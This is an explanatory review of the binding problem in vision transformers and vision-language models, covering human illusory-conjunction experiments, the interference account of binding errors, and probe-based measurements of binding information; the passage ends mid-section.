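# The Binding Problem in Vision Models and Its Effect on Multi-Step Visual Reasoning

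## What binding is and how a vision model processes an image

Binding is the assignment of features such as colour, shape and position to the object they belong to. A vision model can detect red, blue, a square and a circle in a picture and still give the wrong answer when asked what colour the square is. People make the same mistake under some conditions, and psychologists and neuroscientists studied binding for decades before it became a topic in machine learning.

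The binding problem matters in practice because many uses of vision models require multi-step visual reasoning, in which a model must find several visual facts and combine them in sequence. For example, it might have to find the tallest red bar in a chart and then compare it with the bar beside it. Researchers offer four competing accounts of how binding failures relate to failures on such tasks. The first is that objects interfere with each other when a network processes them together, because they share features. The second is that the network represents the correct pairings of features and objects, but its later stages use them poorly. The third is that models fail because they can't examine objects one after another. The fourth is that combining correct facts is a separate weakness, which would remain even if binding were perfect.

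### Two scenes with the same features

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square, circle. Someone who has only the list cannot tell which picture it came from.

Two colours and two shapes allow four kinds of object: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. A scene fits the list if each colour and each shape appears in it at least once. Two sets with two kinds of object fit, namely red square with blue circle and red circle with blue square. All four sets with three kinds fit, because leaving out any one kind still leaves both colours and both shapes. The set with all four kinds also fits, which makes seven in total. If all seven are equally likely, the list leaves log2(7), or about 2.8 bits, unresolved, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

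Knowing there are exactly two objects cuts the seven possible sets to two, and the uncertainty to one bit. A person needs that bit to say what colour the square is. The uncertainty grows fast with the number of features. If three colours and three shapes are all present, there are 265 possible sets of objects (about 8 bits), and with four of each there are 41,503 (a little over 15 bits). Researchers have since used bits to measure how much binding information a network's internal vectors carry.

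### Compositional and conjunctive codes

Whether a network falls into this ambiguity depends on how it represents objects. In a compositional code the same feature units serve every object, so "red" looks the same inside the network whether it comes from a square or a circle. In a conjunctive code each combination has a unit of its own: one for red squares, another for red circles. (In modern networks a "unit" is usually a direction in a space of many numbers rather than a single artificial neuron, but the argument is the same.)

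A compositional code can represent two different scenes identically. Let r, b, s and c be the vectors for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose the network represents an object by adding its features and a scene by adding its objects. The first scene is then (r + s) + (b + c) and the second is (b + s) + (r + c). These sums are equal, so no later stage, however large, can distinguish the scenes. A conjunctive code avoids this problem because the first scene activates the units for "red square" and "blue circle", while the second activates those for "blue square" and "red circle".

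The disadvantage of a conjunctive code is its size. With 8 colours and 8 shapes, a compositional code needs 16 feature units and a conjunctive code needs 64. With 8 sizes as well, they need 24 and 512. Poor generalization may be a bigger problem. In a purely conjunctive code, a red square and a red circle share no active units, so what the network learns about red from squares does not carry over to circles, and a combination that never occurred in training has no trained unit. A compositional code handles a purple triangle it has never seen, provided the training included purple things and triangles.

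A code can be conjunctive for colour and place, with "red, upper left" as a unit, and still represent colour and shape separately. The brain may use a mixed code. *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory* found that a conjunctive model of this general kind reproduces the pattern of errors people make when remembering which feature was where. Position also matters a good deal in artificial networks, since most of them start by processing an image place by place.

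### Binding errors in people

*The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1981) is one of the classic statements of the binding problem in neuroscience. Conventional brain theory could describe which cells were active but not how they were related, for instance that two of them represented parts of the same object. Von der Malsburg proposed that the fine timing of cell activity carries this relation, an idea later known as binding by synchrony.

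Psychologists studied binding through behaviour. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) presents the best-known theory. It proposes that the visual system registers simple features early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Attention, which the paper calls the "glue", then joins these features into objects, but only where a person directs it, one location at a time.

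Their first experiment tested this with a search task. Six people looked at cards holding 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed a key to report whether a target was there. In one condition, called conjunction search, the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Every distractor shared one feature with the target, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to find it. In the other condition the distractors were the same, but the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to find it.

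For the single-feature targets, each extra letter on the card added about 3 milliseconds to the time people took to find the target. For the green T, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds when it was present and 67.1 when it was missing. Someone who checks n letters one at a time and stops at the target will check (n + 1)/2 of them on average, and all n if the target is missing, so the added time per letter should be about half as large when the target is present. The measured ratio was 0.43. On cards with a single letter, the green T was no slower to find than the blue letter or the S, so the difficulty arose only when another object had features that could get mixed up with the target's. Two participants went on to complete 1,664 trials with the green T and still showed no sign of switching from serial to parallel search.

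The claim that conjunctions always require a serial search has not held up so well. In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman reported that people find some conjunctions, such as colour with size, very quickly if the features are easy to tell apart. In an experiment in *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, conjunction search took only 6 to 7 milliseconds per item, while search for orientation alone, one of the component features, took 21. Search speed is therefore weak evidence for or against a binding operation.

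The theory also predicted that if people cannot attend to each object, features should separate from their objects and sometimes recombine wrongly. Treisman and Gelade called the result an illusory conjunction; in machine learning the usual term is binding error. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) studied these errors in five experiments in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. Their everyday example is seeing a green rose in a scene with a red rose and green leaves.

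In one version of their procedure, people saw a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end for about a fifth of a second. They had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention, and then any letters they had seen and their colours. Treisman reported that they wrongly combined colours and letters from the display on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they combined them correctly.

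People might have been guessing or misreading colours. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes in detail another of the experiments, which controlled for this. If the target was a red N, some displays held a green N and a red X, so the target's colour and shape were both present but in different letters. Others held a green N and a brown X, with no red. People who were guessing or misreading colours should report a red N equally often in both. People reported the absent target on 35% of the first kind of display and 22% of the second. So a good part of the errors came from misreading or guessing, and the excess of 13 points looks like misbinding.

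Later researchers have disputed what causes the excess. Treisman and Schmidt found that it vanished when they dropped the digit task, which fits the attention theory. But Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, point out that the version without digits also told people in advance where the target would be, which changed the task. They argue that most published illusory conjunctions occur between close neighbours and may be a product of crowding, the interference between nearby items in peripheral vision. Errors between distant items are rarer. In their own experiments, these errors depended on whether the target lay just inside one of the digits and hardly at all on where the other letter was, which is not what the attention theory predicts. Memory does not fully explain the effect either, because some of it remained when people reported the letter first.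 *Demystifying visual awareness* instead attributes the errors to a double task that is too complex to do at once, an explanation that does not require free-floating features.

The errors are well documented, but their mechanism is not settled. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises Treisman and Schmidt's explanation of why people seldom notice them outside the laboratory: knowledge fills in the pairings that never vary, such as green grass and blue sky, and for the rest, such as the colours of passing cars, nothing alerts a person to the mistake. Familiar pairings can also hide a model's failures, so testing it only on yellow bananas and red fire engines shows little about whether it binds.

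### The problem in artificial networks

Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the earliest neural networks, pointed out a simple form of the problem in 1961. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), the fullest modern treatment, gives the example of a network with units for red, green, apple and pear. A picture of a red apple beside a green pear activates all four units, and so does a picture in which the two fruits have swapped colours. This ambiguity is called the "superposition catastrophe", a term that goes back to von der Malsburg.

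A simple network can avoid the catastrophe by learning separate features for each object. Greff and colleagues point out that the representations of different objects then have no common format, so the network can no longer easily compare them. To judge that two objects match in shape but differ in colour, it needs to encode shape and colour the same way for both. An adequate representation therefore has to keep objects separate and describe them all in the same terms, and neither of the pure codes does both.

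They split the problem into three parts. Segregation means dividing the raw input into meaningful entities, representation means keeping the information about those entities separate, and composition means using the entities to build inferences and predictions. They argue that ordinary networks struggle with all three because the architecture and trained weights fix the routes that information takes, so the networks cannot regroup it to suit each scene.

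The paper's larger thesis, that the binding problem is the underlying cause of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do, is much harder to establish. Its evidence includes image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape and game-playing agents that fail when someone moves the paddle, but these failures could have other causes. The paper is a survey with a unifying argument, and it does not measure how much of any failure comes from binding. It also predates today's large vision-language models.

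### How a vision transformer processes an image

Most current vision models use a vision transformer (ViT), a design that Google researchers introduced in 2020. It works in a few steps.

1. The network cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches.
2. It turns each patch into a vector. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map converts these into a patch token. The network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid, without which it could not tell the top of the image from the bottom.
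3. Many versions add one more vector that belongs to no patch, the summary token, often written [CLS]. Its job is to collect information about the whole image.
4. The tokens exchange information through attention. From each token i the network computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight that token i gives to token j is the softmax, over all j, of q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Token i then receives the weighted average of all the values, which the network adds to what the token already held. Several such operations, known as heads, run side by side.
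5. A small network processes each token separately. Steps 4 and 5 make up one layer, and the model repeats them, usually for somewhere between 12 and 40 layers.

In the two scenes, the colours are unambiguous at the start, because the patch tokens on the left and right of the image are different vectors and each carries the colour of its own patch. Shape is spread across several patches. A patch from the middle of the red square is plain red, and only the patches along the edge contain parts of the outline. For any one token to represent both "red" and "square", attention has to bring it the outline from other patches of the same object, and not from the circle.

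Attention is in principle well suited to binding because its weights depend on the image. This lets the network route information differently for each scene, a flexibility that Greff and colleagues found missing in ordinary networks. But each head outputs a weighted average. If a token spreads its attention over two objects, it receives a single vector that blends their features, which again leaves it unclear which colour belongs to which shape.

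### How contrastive training works

A network's training, rather than its design, determines what it learns to keep. Many vision encoders are trained contrastively on images and captions. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each reduces its input to a single vector. When the image network is a ViT, the image vector comes from the summary token. For each training batch of N image-caption pairs, the program computes the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j, then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatched ones low. For image i the loss is −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)], where τ is a learned parameter that controls how strongly differences between scores affect the loss. The loss for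 each caption has the same form but compares the caption with every image in the batch. Training minimises the average of all these losses.

This loss has no term for objects. Suppose a batch includes our first scene with the caption "a red square and a blue circle". The image vector only has to match that caption better than the others in the batch, which will be about things like dogs, kitchens and football matches. A list of features is enough for that. Binding lowers the loss only if the batch also contains the swapped scene or its caption, which is rare in a random sample from the internet. The loss therefore puts little direct pressure on the summary token to record which colour belongs to which shape, though a network may learn some binding because it helps with something else.

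### How a vision-language model uses the result

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images in text. The most common open design connects a vision encoder, often a ViT trained like CLIP, to a large language model through a small adapter network.

The adapter takes the encoder's patch tokens, usually from one of its last layers, and converts each into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. An encoder that splits a 336 by 336 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels produces 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. The converted image tokens go into the language model's input sequence along with the tokens of the user's question. The language model then applies its own attention to the whole sequence and produces the answer one word at a time. Some designs merge neighbouring patch tokens to save computation. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish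 little about their internals.

Evidence that CLIP confuses the two scenes does not by itself show that a VLM built on CLIP's encoder must confuse them. CLIP compares an image with a caption through one vector, whereas a VLM of this kind typically discards the summary token and receives hundreds of patch tokens. These may still hold the pairing of colours and shapes even if the summary token has lost it. The VLM can also fail at later stages, since the adapter may drop information and the language model may attend to the wrong tokens.

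### Three things that "binding" can mean

Grouping means treating certain patches as one object. If the red square covers twenty patches, the network has to mark those twenty as belonging together, and as distinct from a second red square that touches the first. Feature assignment means pairing red with square and blue with circle. Linking connects an object to a word, so that when a question contains "the square", the language model uses the square's tokens.

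A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Shown two touching red squares, it may report only one, which is a grouping failure even though the colour and shape are correct. In the first scene, it may represent both objects correctly but match the word "square" to the circle's tokens and answer "blue". A user cannot distinguish this error from a failure of feature assignment by the answer alone.

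The jobs affect one another, at least in people. In Prinzmetal's experiment, people briefly saw rows of circles, two of which contained a short line, and reported whether they had seen a plus sign. When one line was vertical and the other horizontal, people reported a plus that was not there on 22% of trials if the lines were in the same row and on 15% if they were in different rows, even though the lines were equally far apart. How people grouped the circles influenced which features they joined.

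Greff and colleagues' segregation corresponds to grouping, and their representation problem includes feature assignment. Linking is closer to one of the cognitive binding problems they list, attaching knowledge to something perceived. Here, "binding" without a qualifier means feature assignment, and a binding error is a report of an object that combines features of two different objects. Other papers use the word differently. One team may say that a vision transformer binds because its patch tokens reveal which patches belong to the same object, while another says that a model built on the same transformer does not bind because it mixes up colours. Both can be right, since the first team means grouping and the second means feature assignment.

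## The view that shared features interfere when objects are processed together

The interference view holds that a network mixes up objects because it represents all of them with the same features. Declan Campbell, Taylor Webb, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues developed it from older work on the limits of human memory and attention. They treat binding errors as a drawback of the compositional code that lets a model generalise, because the features it reuses to describe new objects are also the ones it can mix up when it processes several objects at once.

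*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) compares VLMs to people who get only a glimpse of a scene. On this view, a VLM processes the whole image in parallel and cannot attend to one object at a time the way people normally do. If so, its errors should depend on how much the objects' features overlap as well as on how many objects there are.

### Why reuse should cause confusion

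Frankland, Webb and Cohen set out the theory behind this view in *No Coincidence, George*. The title is a reply to the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reach a similar limit when they identify tones by pitch or judge at a glance how many dots they see. Miller concluded that the resemblance was a coincidence, but Frankland and colleagues argue that all three limits follow from the way people represent things.

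Their argument starts from two ways of handling more situations than anyone could learn separate codes for. One is to use a compositional code. The other is to give similar things similar codes, which Frankland, Webb and colleagues call semantic coding in a later, longer version of the manuscript. With a semantic code, a person who knows that red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange berries. Both methods help with generalisation, but they also make the codes of different objects more alike, and so easier to confuse when there is any noise.

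A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system has 1,000 bits with which to represent any one of 1,000 objects. If the codes have no structure, they can all differ from one another in 500 bits, so a few errors do no harm. Now let half of the bits represent colour and the other half shape, with about 32 values of each. Two objects of the same colour then differ only in the half for shape, by about 250 bits. If the system instead lines up all 1,000 objects along a single scale, such as hue, and spaces the codes evenly, neighbours differ in one bit, and a single error turns one into the other. (Frankland and colleagues give a much higher figure for the unstructured codes, about 990 bits, because they use a general upper limit that binary codes of this size cannot reach. The ranking comes out the same.)

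They also simulated the trade-off between generalisation and identification. Each object was a pair of values, for instance a colour and a position, with 256 possible values of each, and the similarity of two values fell off exponentially with the distance between them. To measure generalisation, they had the system pick which of two objects was more like a probe. To measure identification, they gave it one feature of an object in a set and had it report the other feature. With a very narrow similarity curve, the system could pick out one object among 256, which takes 8 bits. With a curve wide enough for good generalisation, it reached about 3 bits at most, enough to tell eight objects apart, however many objects were in the set.

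The limit appeared in this simulation even though each object's two features were already joined. The theory therefore predicts confusion between similar objects even in a system that binds correctly, so such confusion in a model is not necessarily a binding failure.

The result also depends on noise. With perfect precision, even a very faint similarity is enough to rank two objects correctly, and the trade-off disappears. Frankland and colleagues discovered this through a bug, when an earlier simulation with no added noise still produced the trade-off because the computer rounds its numbers. They conclude that no physical system could be precise enough to avoid it. Their simulations suggest that very little noise is needed, but they don't show how much a given vision model has.

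They describe two ways around the limit. Practice can create dedicated codes for combinations that come up often, so that a person remembers a familiar date as one item rather than eight digits. Creating these codes takes too long for new combinations, where the remedy is to process objects one after another, which is slower. Quickly joining the features of each object also helps, but only partly, because the joined objects can still resemble each other.

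### A formula for the trade-off

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025, including Campbell, Webb, Frankland and Cohen) derives exact formulas for the trade-off. It considers a system that compares items by similarity but has limited resolution. The system registers two items as similar if they lie within some distance ε of each other, and registers no similarity beyond that distance. The share of all possible items that lie within ε of a typical item is called b, so a small b means that each item overlaps with few others.

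The system receives two items and a probe. In the identification test the probe is identical to one of the items. The other item also lies within ε of the probe with probability b, and in that case the system has to guess. Its chance of being right is

p_I = (1 − b) × 1 + b × ½ = 1 − b/2

In the similarity test the probe is a new item, and the system has to pick whichever of the two items is closer to it. If exactly one item lies within ε of the probe, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), the system is right. If both do or neither does, it guesses. This gives

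p_S = ½ + b(1 − b) = ½ + b − b²

When b is close to 0, identification is perfect and similarity judgements are at chance. As b grows to ½, similarity judgements improve to 75% correct and identification drops to 75%. Beyond ½ both get worse. (These formulas assume that items are spread evenly. If some regions are more crowded than others, p_S is lower by the variance of b.)

For n items the chance of identifying the right one becomes

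p_I = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

When n is large, this is close to 1/(nb), because about nb of the items look like the probe and the system in effect picks one of them at random. The table gives some values.

| Items shown | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 44% | 10% | 5% |

Nurisso and colleagues tested the theory on networks of different sizes. They trained a very small one on similarity judgements about 50 points arranged in a circle. Identification and similarity judgements both improved until the network came close to the theoretical boundary, after which identification kept improving while similarity judgements got worse. In an image classifier for bird species, they varied how much the training rewarded recognising a species and judging which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative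 of a third. More weight on relatedness improved those judgements and made recognition worse.

The evidence from VLMs is thinner. Two models had to say which of four shapes in the corners of an image was nearest to a red cross, and their accuracy fell once the cross was beyond a certain distance from the shapes. This is evidence of the limited resolution that the theory assumes, but not of the trade-off it predicts. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 conference version that nobody has yet demonstrated the trade-off in large vision-language models.

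They also acknowledge that the formulas don't cover compositional codes. The formulas can explain why a model shown many colours mistakes orange for red, but explaining why it attaches red to the wrong shape needs a theory of how features combine. The researchers expect the limits to hold at any scale, but the formula doesn't settle this, because the steep fall with n assumes that b stays fixed. A larger network might have a smaller b and lose much less as the number of items grows, although within this theory it would then generalise less well.

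### Three experiments on the models of 2024

Campbell and colleagues tested the view on four commercial VLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4v and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results apply to that earlier generation.

The first experiment was a version of Treisman and Gelade's visual search, with 4 to 50 distractors per image and a target in half of the images. In the easy condition, the models had to find a green circle among red circles. In conjunction search, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Two more sets used three-dimensional objects, and each of the four sets had 1,000 images. All the models found the target with the unique colour every time, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with 5 objects, and their accuracy dropped substantially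 as the number of objects grew.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that models can't see small objects in a crowded picture, since crowding did no harm when colour alone was enough. But the two conditions differ in more than the need to bind. The easy one had one kind of distractor and the hard one had two, whereas Treisman and Gelade used the same distractors in both. The easy one also never required the model to recognise a shape, so a model that sometimes misreads a T as an L will do worse in the hard condition even if it never attaches a colour to the wrong letter. A search for one shape among the same mixed distractors would have separated these explanations from a failure to bind.

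The models were prompted to describe each shape in the image before answering, so they were already working through the objects one at a time in words. Listing the objects did not remove whatever caused the errors.

In the second experiment the models counted between 1 and 20 objects. They were very accurate up to 5 and much worse from 6 upwards, roughly where people start to fail when they estimate a number without counting. Campbell and colleagues also asked four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse) to draw between 1 and 10 animals or foods of one kind, and had people count the results. The generators had a similar limit.

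In some of the counting images, every object had the same colour and shape. In others, only the colour or only the shape varied, and in the rest, each object had a unique colour and shape. The VLMs did best when all the objects were different and worst when they were all the same. Campbell and colleagues argue that this is because objects that look different use different features, so their representations overlap less and interfere less with each other.

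That may be true, but it is hard to see it as a binding failure of the kind that attaches a colour to the wrong shape. Exchanging colours or shapes among ten red circles changes nothing, and a model can still count ten different objects correctly if it pairs every colour with the wrong shape. To count identical objects, a model has to tell them apart, and only their positions differ. Frankland and colleagues model human counting as an association between numbers and sets of positions, and in their model errors arise partly because the positions become harder to keep apart as objects are added. Position is a feature too, so one can call this binding, but it is closer to grouping than to pairing colours with shapes.

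The language model could also produce the same pattern by itself. It was again prompted to describe each object before giving the total, and ten identical phrases are easier to lose count of than ten different ones. So the counting result fits the broad claim that similar things interfere, but it is weak evidence about whether models bind features correctly.

The third experiment comes closest to a direct test. Campbell and colleagues measured the overlap in a scene by counting what they call feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle make a triplet, because the X has the same colour as one of the triangles and the triangles have the same shape. A yellow X and two green triangles would have the same colours and shapes, so a model that loses track of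 which colour goes with which shape may report a yellow X that isn't there.

The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. Campbell and colleagues scored each list by its edit distance from the correct one, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Errors increased with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. The image generators showed the same pattern when drawing such scenes from a description.

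Scenes with few triplets are easier for models, which suggests that shared features themselves cause errors, as the interference theory predicts. For instance, a model that looks up the colour of "the triangle" will find both green and yellow. If models simply lost the pairings and recombined features at random, scenes with few triplets should be at least as hard. A red square and a blue circle share nothing and so contain no triplet, but they are the standard example of a scene that a feature list leaves ambiguous. Three objects with nothing in common can exchange colours in five wrong ways, while the green X and the two triangles have only one wrong arrangement.

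The scoring is the weak point, because edit distance counts omitted objects and misread colours as well as false combinations. Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets by varying how many different colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets will tend to have more lookalikes, which a model may skip or list twice. The scores therefore show that scenes are harder to describe when their objects share features, but working out how many of the mistakes were false combinations would take a control like Prinzmetal's.

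### Measuring overlap inside a model

Campbell and colleagues had no access to the internal vectors of the commercial models, so they could only observe the models' answers. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap directly in three open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

They looked for a concept vector for each concept, meaning a direction in the space of image tokens that represents it. Their most successful method uses averages. To find the vector for "red square", they made images containing only one red square, placed at 81 different positions, and averaged the relevant image tokens that the language model would receive. They then subtracted the average over all concepts, to remove what every object has in common, and scaled the result to length one. They did this for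 all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes.

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, and which colour or shape they shared made little difference. A compositional code would produce this pattern. If the vector for "red square" is roughly a red part plus a square part, it shares the red part with "red circle" and the square part with "blue square".

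An average might pick up something that the model never uses, so Savietto and colleagues also intervened. To turn concept A into concept B, they changed every image token h to

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

where v_A and v_B are the two concept vectors. The formula takes out however much of A the token contains and puts in the same amount of B. After they swapped red for blue in this way, Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as a blue one. In 300 such swaps on photographs, the models reported the new colour 84.7% of the time for Qwen, 88.4% for InternVL and 95.7% for Gemma. The vectors came from drawings of plain shapes and yet worked on photographs, which is good evidence that these models use one code for a colour across very different objects.

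Swapping whole objects, such as a red square for a blue triangle, was a harder test. Savietto and colleagues counted a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still answered correctly about an unrelated object in the scene. Qwen passed in 78.1% of cases, Gemma in 75.3% and InternVL in 35.9%. Swapping only the shape of things in photographs succeeded in just 1% to 26% of cases. The researchers suggest that "square" in a drawing is too different from the many ways real things can be square.

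They also tried concept vectors taken from probes that could tell, almost without error, whether a colour was present in an image. Swapping colours along the directions these probes had learned worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. A probe can read information from a model's vectors in a way the model does not, so a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that the model uses that information.

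To relate the vectors to errors, Savietto and colleagues returned to visual search, showing the models 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asking, for example, whether the image contained a purple heart. For each image they calculated the similarity between the target's vector and that of the most similar distractor, then grouped the images by that similarity. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When distractors were similar to the target, the models tended to miss targets and to report absent ones.

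These correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is. They describe averages over groups of images, which hide the variation between single images. The similarity of two vectors also depends mostly on whether the objects share a feature, so the measure does little more than record whether any distractor shares a colour or a shape with the target. The experiment therefore repeats, on three more models, the finding that distractors similar to the target make search harder, and the geometry adds little. The experiment also can't distinguish joining features wrongly from misreading a shape. If an image contains a purple star and a blue heart and the model reports a purple heart, it may have joined purple to the wrong shape or misread the star as a heart.

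The geometry of the concept vectors explains more in a test with colours alone. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to say which was most like another colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity of the concept vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). This seems to be because the models encode hue unevenly. For instance, hues that English speakers call green lie closer together than their distance on the colour wheel would suggest. Here the internal vectors explain something that the picture doesn't, but the test concerns mistaking one colour for another, not pairing colours with shapes.

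The swaps show that the concept vectors affect a model's output, but none of the evidence so far shows that overlap between the vectors causes binding errors. Testing that would require reducing the overlap between two vectors and checking whether the errors become rarer. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. The red square and the blue circle mostly occupy different image tokens, so "red" can point in the same direction everywhere without causing confusion, as long as the tokens stay separate. The confusion must arise where information from several tokens is combined. Savietto and colleagues analysed only the output of the vision stage, and they say that the language model may account for some of the failures.

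### Does a binding error show that a code is compositional?

Campbell and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the binding errors of VLMs are a sign of a desirable property, compositional coding. They argue that if VLMs used a conjunctive code, objects would not interfere with each other and there would be no binding problem. Since VLMs do have a binding problem, their codes must be compositional, perhaps because such large and varied training data forced them to generalise.

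A model's wrong answers alone cannot show that shared features interfere, because binding errors can have other causes. A model with a separate code for every combination may still confuse "red square" with "red circle" if the two codes are similar or noisy. A model may also have received the image at too low a resolution to tell the shapes apart, or it may guess the more common combination.

CLIP is an awkward case for the argument because it makes the errors that a purely compositional code would produce without having such a code. *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that CLIP matches images to captions as though it had only a bag of concepts, yet probes can recover the objects from either the image vector or the text vector alone. It also reports that the vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for its objects. If each object vector were just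 the sum of a colour and a shape, no probe could tell apart scenes with swapped colours. The paper finds that CLIP builds its object vectors in a more complicated way.

The conclusion may still be right for the three models that Savietto and colleagues studied, because the colour swaps support it without relying on errors. But a network with a compositional code need not have a binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, distinguish whether a network can reuse individual features from whether it links them into objects. A network could reuse "red" everywhere and also mark which object each red belongs to, which Greff and colleagues require of an adequate representation.

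Campbell and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning on scenes with many objects reduced binding errors, it would do so by replacing shared features with dedicated ones, which would make the model generalise less well. They would rather give models a way to process images serially, and note that showing the parts of a visual analogy problem as separate images helped. Their warning about fine-tuning assumes that the shared features cause the errors. If the image tokens contain the right pairings but the language model uses them poorly, training could improve that later step without changing the shared features.

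## The view that the binding information is present but poorly read out

According to the interference view, binding errors arise because objects share features. Other researchers argue that trained vision encoders do represent which features go together, and that this information is lost later, either when the network compresses the image into one vector or when that vector is compared with a caption. If they are right, the mistakes of a model like CLIP are weak evidence of what its image encoder has learned, and a better way of reading the encoder's output could prevent many of those mistakes.

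The evidence comes mainly from probes, small classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal vectors. Some test feature assignment and others test grouping.

### Measuring binding in bits

Accuracy on a binding test depends on how many answers the test allows and how often features repeat, so results from different tests are hard to compare. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits instead. They describe each scene with two lists. The feature code F records, for every feature, whether it appears anywhere in the scene. The object code O records, for every possible object, whether that object is there. If Z is a representation of the scene inside a network, such as the summary token, then the binding information in Z is

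I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before observing Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after observing it. In the example of the two scenes with swapped colours, H(O) is one bit. A vector that records only the four features leaves H(O|Z) at one bit, while one that distinguishes the scenes reduces it to zero.

Most test sets vary the features as well as the pairings, and then even a plain list of features reduces the uncertainty about objects, since a scene without red can't contain a red square. To remove this part, Huang and colleagues condition on the feature code:

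I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The subtraction is exact because the objects present determine the features present, so the information Z contains about F is included in the information it contains about O. Dividing each quantity by its maximum, H(O) or H(O|F), gives the fraction of the uncertainty that Z removes.

The researchers find H(O) by counting the scenes that a test set allows. They can't observe H(O|Z) directly, so they train a probe to predict the objects from Z and use its average loss on new images. That loss equals H(O|Z) plus a penalty for the probe's shortcomings, so the method can only underestimate the binding information. With 64 possible objects, the object code has too many values for a single classifier. The researchers instead train one probe per object, give each probe the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, and add up the losses.

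Their main test set, ColorShape, has eight colours and eight shapes, giving 64 possible objects. For each image, a program picks six colours and six shapes, then scatters 18 of the 36 objects they can form without overlap, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appears. Each choice of colours and shapes permits about 8.06 billion sets of 18 objects. The test images use 131 such choices, none of which occur in training, so H(O) is log2(8.06 billion × 131), or 39.9 bits. The features account for 7.0 of these bits and the pairings for the other 32.9.

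The encoder was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions. The table shows how much each probe recovered.

| Vectors and probe | Binding information | Share of 39.9 bits | Share beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
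| Patch tokens, attention probe | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

In DINOv2, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the patch tokens held nearly all of it. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so matching images to text can't have caused the loss in its summary token.

A linear probe, which adds up the entries of a vector with fixed weights, recovered almost nothing from the summary token beyond the features. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply entries with one another, recovered three times as many bits. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the token contains little besides features. A deep network with about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe recovered only 1.5 more bits, which suggests that there is not much left to find.

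Huang and colleagues then built a quadratic probe that scores "red square" as the product of a colour part for red and a shape part for square, using the same red part for every red object. With this restriction, the probe recovered only 2.4 bits less binding information. The summary token therefore appears to store much of its binding information in a form that combines reusable features while keeping the combinations distinct, as Greff and colleagues required of an adequate representation.

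The attention probe for the patch tokens works like a single attention head with a learned query for each possible object, followed by a quadratic readout. When an object was in the image, the highest attention weight for its query was almost always on one of the object's patches.

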